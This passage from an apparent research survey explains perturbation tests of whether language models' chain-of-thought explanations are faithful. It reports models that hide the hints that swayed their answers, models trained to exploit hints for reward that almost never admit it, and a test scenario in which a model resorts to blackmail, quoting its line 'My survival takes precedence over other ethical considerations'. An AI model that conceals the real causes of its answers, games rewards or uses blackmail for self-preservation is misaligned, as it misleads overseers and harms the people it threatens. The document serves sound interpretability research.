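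In a real network, noise may also produce embeddings unlike those of any word, which may make components unrelated to cities behave strangely. Zhang and Nanda prefer swaps for this reason. But a swap needs a suitable replacement, usually with the same number of tokens, and the result applies only to that pair. Prompt tests involve the same choice. Replacing "Oslo" with "Bergen" keeps the sentence natural and shows whether the model's output depends on the city's name, while deleting the sentence also removes the information that a meeting took place.

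Each copied state comes from a real run, but a clean state surrounded by corrupted ones may be a combination that never occurs naturally. Redundancy can also mislead the tester. If two components both carry the information "Paris" and either is enough to produce the answer, copying one clean state into the corrupted run restores the answer, so each component appears fully responsible. Copying one corrupted state into the clean run changes nothing, so neither appears to matter. A tester who patches in both directions can recognise the redundancy from this disagreement.

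## Changing a language model's reasoning text and testing its self-explanations

Language models can also explain their answers in words, either by writing out their reasoning before they answer (a "chain of thought") or by giving reasons afterwards if the user asks. These explanations can be plausible without being faithful, so researchers test them by perturbation. They edit the prompt, then check whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the edit. They also edit the reasoning, because the model takes its earlier text as input when it writes the answer.

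### Adding a cue and reading the explanation

Turpin and colleagues devised the usual test for chains of thought in 2023. Parcalabescu and Frank explain in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) that the tester adds a cue irrelevant to the right answer. The cue might be a remark suggesting answer A, or a set of worked examples whose answer is always A. If the model switches to A but its reasoning gives other grounds and omits the cue, the reasoning fails the test. Turpin and colleagues found that such cues changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning.

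Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, trained small models to classify examples and explain the result. To automate the search for a cue, they trained another model, the editor, to insert a few words that would change the classification. In one example, the first sentence described a man in a black suit and the second "a tall person in a suit", and the classifier called the pair neutral. When the editor made the suit blue in the second sentence, the classifier correctly switched to contradiction, but its explanation was that a man is not a tall person.

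For one type of model, insertions changed the classification in 67% of the SNLI test cases. In 55% of those, or 37% of all cases, the explanation contained none of the inserted words. On a set of common-sense questions, the highest share of all cases with this failure was 59%. These percentages depend on how many insertions the editor tries. It tried four at each of four places, and Atanasova and colleagues expect that more attempts would find more failures.

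In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) changed a whole fact instead of inserting a word or two. They asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited skills, character and age but never gender. When they swapped only the genders, GPT-3.5 chose the 54-year-old woman 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender. Both versions of the question are realistic, so off-distribution inputs are unlikely to explain the change in its answers.

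To do this on a larger scale, they had GPT-4o list the facts in a question and rewrite the question with one of them changed or removed. They measured a fact's effect as the average shift in the distribution of answers, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the distribution doesn't change. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between the facts' effects and how often the explanations cited them.

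In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The model has to pick which man is generally incompetent, and "undetermined" is one of the options.

| Fact | GPT-3.5, effect | GPT-3.5, share of explanations citing it | GPT-4o, effect | GPT-4o, share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
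| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

Both models nearly always answered "undetermined" and explained that the situation was ambiguous. Without the information about wealth, the situation was just as ambiguous, but both models often picked the man who asked for help. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models decline when a question mentions social status, a reason the explanations leave out.

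GPT-3.5 still scores 0.72 on this question because the score is a correlation, which can be high even when explanations omit an influential fact. GPT-4o scores −0.34. Over 30 questions of this kind, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the uncertainty ranges overlap too much to rank the models with confidence.

Explanations can also cite facts that had little effect. On a medical question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations always cited the patient's vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, and never her mental state, which had an effect of 0.32. The 0.07 figure is weaker evidence than the 0.32 figure because other details, such as the patient's collapse, may carry some of the same information as her vital signs. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes mishandles correlated facts.

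### Hints and reasoning models

Developers now train many models to write long chains of thought before answering. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two such models by adding six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions. Young (2026) reports its main results in *Lie to Me*. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. When further training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

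Young repeated the hint experiment on 12 open-weight models, some released as late as early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of the six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in all. The share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The low rates of 2025 are therefore not typical of all reasoning models. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, averaging 53.9% for hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user and 35.5% for hints that appeal to consistency.

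These percentages depend on how one decides whether a passage acknowledges a hint. Young found in earlier work that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The percentages also cover only cases where the hint changed the answer, so each model is graded on a different set of questions. An answer can also change by chance, so a single run with a hint and one without can't establish that the hint made the difference, as Herrewijnen and colleagues warn. Young turned off random sampling, which should reduce this problem.

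A keyword search also found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that final answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning, including harmless steps. Comparing how often answers omit hints with how often they omit other steps would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

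### When the explanation leaves out the hint

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can be accurate in what it includes even if it leaves something out, as any short explanation must. They gave hints to three small models and found that at least 80% of the answers the hints influenced came with reasoning that didn't mention the hint. They then replaced this reasoning with three dots. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed, so the reasoning had affected those answers despite omitting the hint.

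They also sampled many chains of thought for each question and looked at those that ended in the hinted answer. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B, but below 50% for the other two models. They take this to suggest that many single explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful. For hints hidden in metadata or in a visual pattern, sampling more chains made little difference.

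The 90% figure is less reassuring for a user who reads only one explanation. If each chain mentions the hint with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ chains does so is $1 - (1-p)^k$. With 16 chains, a $p$ of only 13% gives about 90%, yet a user who reads one chain would miss the hint 87% of the time. Whether we call an explanation that omits the hint incomplete or unfaithful, it fails someone checking if the model defers to authority. Zaman and Srivastava's point matters more to someone who wants to know whether the written steps led to the answer, and testing that requires changing the steps.

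### Cutting reasoning short and inserting mistakes

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports tests that changed the reasoning text of a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer immediately. In another, they replaced a sentence with a version containing a mistake, let the model write the rest of the reasoning, and then asked for the answer.

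In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two percentages and chose 7.2%. When the 24% in its reasoning was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%, so its answer clearly depended on the written steps.

The table gives results for five of the eight sets. The scores in the middle columns measure how often the answer differed from the original, averaged over the places where the researchers cut or edited the reasoning. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

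| Questions | Reasoning cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

Reasoning can affect answers without improving them. On LogiQA, it raised accuracy by only one point, but cutting it short changed many answers. Lanham and colleagues also tested two ways reasoning could help regardless of its content. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the benefit did not come from extra computing time. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, so its exact wording probably did not carry hidden information.

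A low score is harder to interpret. In the earlier problem, Anna buys three boxes of 12 eggs and breaks four, and the model's first line is "12 × 3 = 36". Suppose a tester changes this line to "12 × 3 = 38" and the model still answers 32. The model may have worked out the answer directly from the prompt without ever using the line. It may normally use the product from the line but be able to recompute it from the 12 and the 3 in the prompt. Or it may have corrected the mistake by writing "Wait, 12 × 3 is 36" before going on, in which case the written reasoning did affect the answer, through the correction.

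A tester can usually detect a correction by reading the continuation, and can prevent one by asking for the answer immediately. Distinguishing unused reasoning from redundant reasoning is harder. The tester could delete the box size from the prompt and keep the altered line. If the model then answers 34, it is able to take the product from its reasoning, though it may not have done so when the prompt included the box size.

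Larger models may have done worse on these tests because their written reasoning was more often redundant. On seven of the eight sets, removing the reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. The larger model could answer more of the questions without writing anything down. The format of the reasoning also matters. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports that corrupting a model's reasoning changed its answers much more often when the model had split the question into smaller ones than when it had written an ordinary chain of thought.

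Recent reasoning models often recover from disruptions to their reasoning text. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) disrupted the reasoning of nine open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine could solve. The seven types of disruption included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then continued eight times from the disrupted text. In most settings, at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer for nearly every problem. Larger models recovered more reliably, and early disruptions did more harm than late ones.

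Inserting irrelevant or misleading text into these models' reasoning could more than triple the length of what followed, and often triggered phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". The models were evidently responding to the inserted text, although by Lanham and colleagues' measure they would seem to make little use of their reasoning. Rewording removed expressions of doubt, shortened the reasoning and lowered accuracy, although the content was meant to stay the same. So Lanham and colleagues' finding that wording hardly matters may not hold for models trained to check their own work.

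### Letting the model write the replacement

Another weakness of tests with handwritten mistakes is that the model might never write "12 × 3 = 38" itself, so its response to that line may be weak evidence of how it treats its own reasoning. This is the same problem of off-distribution inputs, here within a chain of thought.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model supply the alternatives. To score a sentence, they

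1. keep the reasoning before it and have the model write everything from that point again, 100 times;
2. have the model continue another 100 times with the original sentence in place;
3. drop the runs from step 1 in which the new sentence means much the same as the original;
4. compute the KL divergence between the two distributions of final answers.

If 40% of the answers are right without the sentence and 90% are right with it, and all the wrong answers are the same, the score is 0.75. The model wrote every replacement itself in that context, so the method resembles conditional replacement.

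Resampling gives different results from demanding an answer after each sentence. When Bogdan and colleagues demanded answers from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, calculations had the largest effect. With resampling, plans and expressions of doubt scored higher. One of their problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits to get 20, but the answer is 19 because the leading 6 needs only three bits. Suppose the model then writes that it should check the leading digit. If it had to answer at that point, it would probably still give 20, so the sentence would seem unimportant. Resampling would include the effect of the calculation that the sentence leads to.

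Bogdan and colleagues chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. If the model always got the right answer, every sentence would score close to zero, however much the model relied on its reasoning as a whole. The method also takes a lot of compute. The average chain had 144 sentences, so scoring every sentence in a chain of that length would take at least 14,400 continuations.

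*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared resampled sentences with inserted ones in scenarios where a model with private information about someone may resort to blackmail. Sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns hardly changed the blackmail rate when the researchers wrote them or took them from another model or context. Sentences that the model itself generated at the same point in its reasoning had larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. A tester who used only handwritten sentences might have concluded that the reasoning didn't matter.

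Some of this difference may come from the content of the sentences, because the researchers matched them only by general meaning. A doubt that refers to the details of the situation is probably more persuasive than a general one. Resampling also can't test a sentence that the model would never write.

A model may also return to an idea after the sentence expressing it is removed, which makes that sentence look unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four attempts. Removing them hardly changed the distribution of outcomes (KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003), so self-preservation was probably not the motive. Plans to use the private information were harder to remove and had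 larger effects. Those larger effects are less certain, because runs in which a plan never returns may differ from the others in other ways too.

The same approach shows how a hint can influence a model's answer without appearing in the reasoning. Macar and colleagues found 40 questions on which a hint raised the probability of the hinted wrong answer by at least ten percentage points, based on 100 runs with the hint and 100 without. For each question, they took a chain of thought that led to the hinted answer but didn't mention the hint. They copied its first sentence into a prompt without the hint, then its first two sentences, and so on. From each point, they let the model finish 100 times.

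The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. The word "Wait" was also 30% less common in reasoning written with a hint. The hint therefore biased many small steps, which carried its influence to the answer. This supports Zaman and Srivastava's view that the written steps can be part of the real cause. It also means that someone who reads the reasoning to learn why the model chose that answer will find an argument the model might not have made without the hint.

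### Consistency or faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of these tests measures faithfulness. Cue tests and edits to the reasoning compare a model's outputs with one another to see whether they are consistent. A model could pass even if it produced its answer by one internal process and a matching explanation by another. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that consistency is necessary for faithfulness, but not that it is sufficient.

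They also ran the existing tests on the same 11 models, which nobody had done before. For two of the models, the table gives the percentage of 100 SNLI examples that passed each test.

| Test | LLaMA-2-7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Words inserted in the prompt | 65 | 58 |
| Suggested answer | 1 | 100 |
| Reasoning cut short | 53 | 0 |
| Reasoning replaced by dots | 57 | 0 |
| Mistake inserted in the reasoning | 58 | 0 |
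| Reasoning reworded | 47 | 100 |

GPT-2, a small model from 2019, hardly responds to inserted text, so its answer stays the same whatever the tester does. It therefore passes the tests that require a stable answer and fails those that require a change. Because its scores of 0 and 100 all reflect this insensitivity, averaging them would be meaningless.

The objection is stronger against a passed test than a failed one. When Matton and colleagues swapped the nurses' genders, they found that GPT-3.5's choice depends on gender, so an explanation implying that gender played no part is misleading, whatever happens inside the network. Passing a test is much weaker evidence that an explanation is faithful. Lanham and colleagues present each of their tests as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, not as proof of faithfulness.

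Parcalabescu and Frank propose comparing how the model uses its input for the answer and for the explanation. They compute Shapley values for the prompt's words in each case, and acknowledge that the comparison still measures consistency. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, object that Shapley values rely on off-distribution prompts. They use activation patching instead, which also lets them compare the network layers involved. In a test on a small Gemma model, they swapped a few words to turn illogical statements into logical ones. Patching gave the swapped words more weight than the rest in nearly 95% of cases, while Shapley values did so in only 12% of the logical versions.

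*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts individual reasoning steps and also tracks how the model's internal states change. This can help show whether a step influenced the computation even when the answer stays the same.

Access to the internals doesn't settle whether an explanation is true, though. If a model declines a loan, "because the income is too low" and "because the income is too high" would probably draw on the same words in the prompt and mostly the same parts of the network, so both could score well on either measure. But they imply opposite predictions about the effect of a higher income, which a tester can check by changing the income and running the model again.
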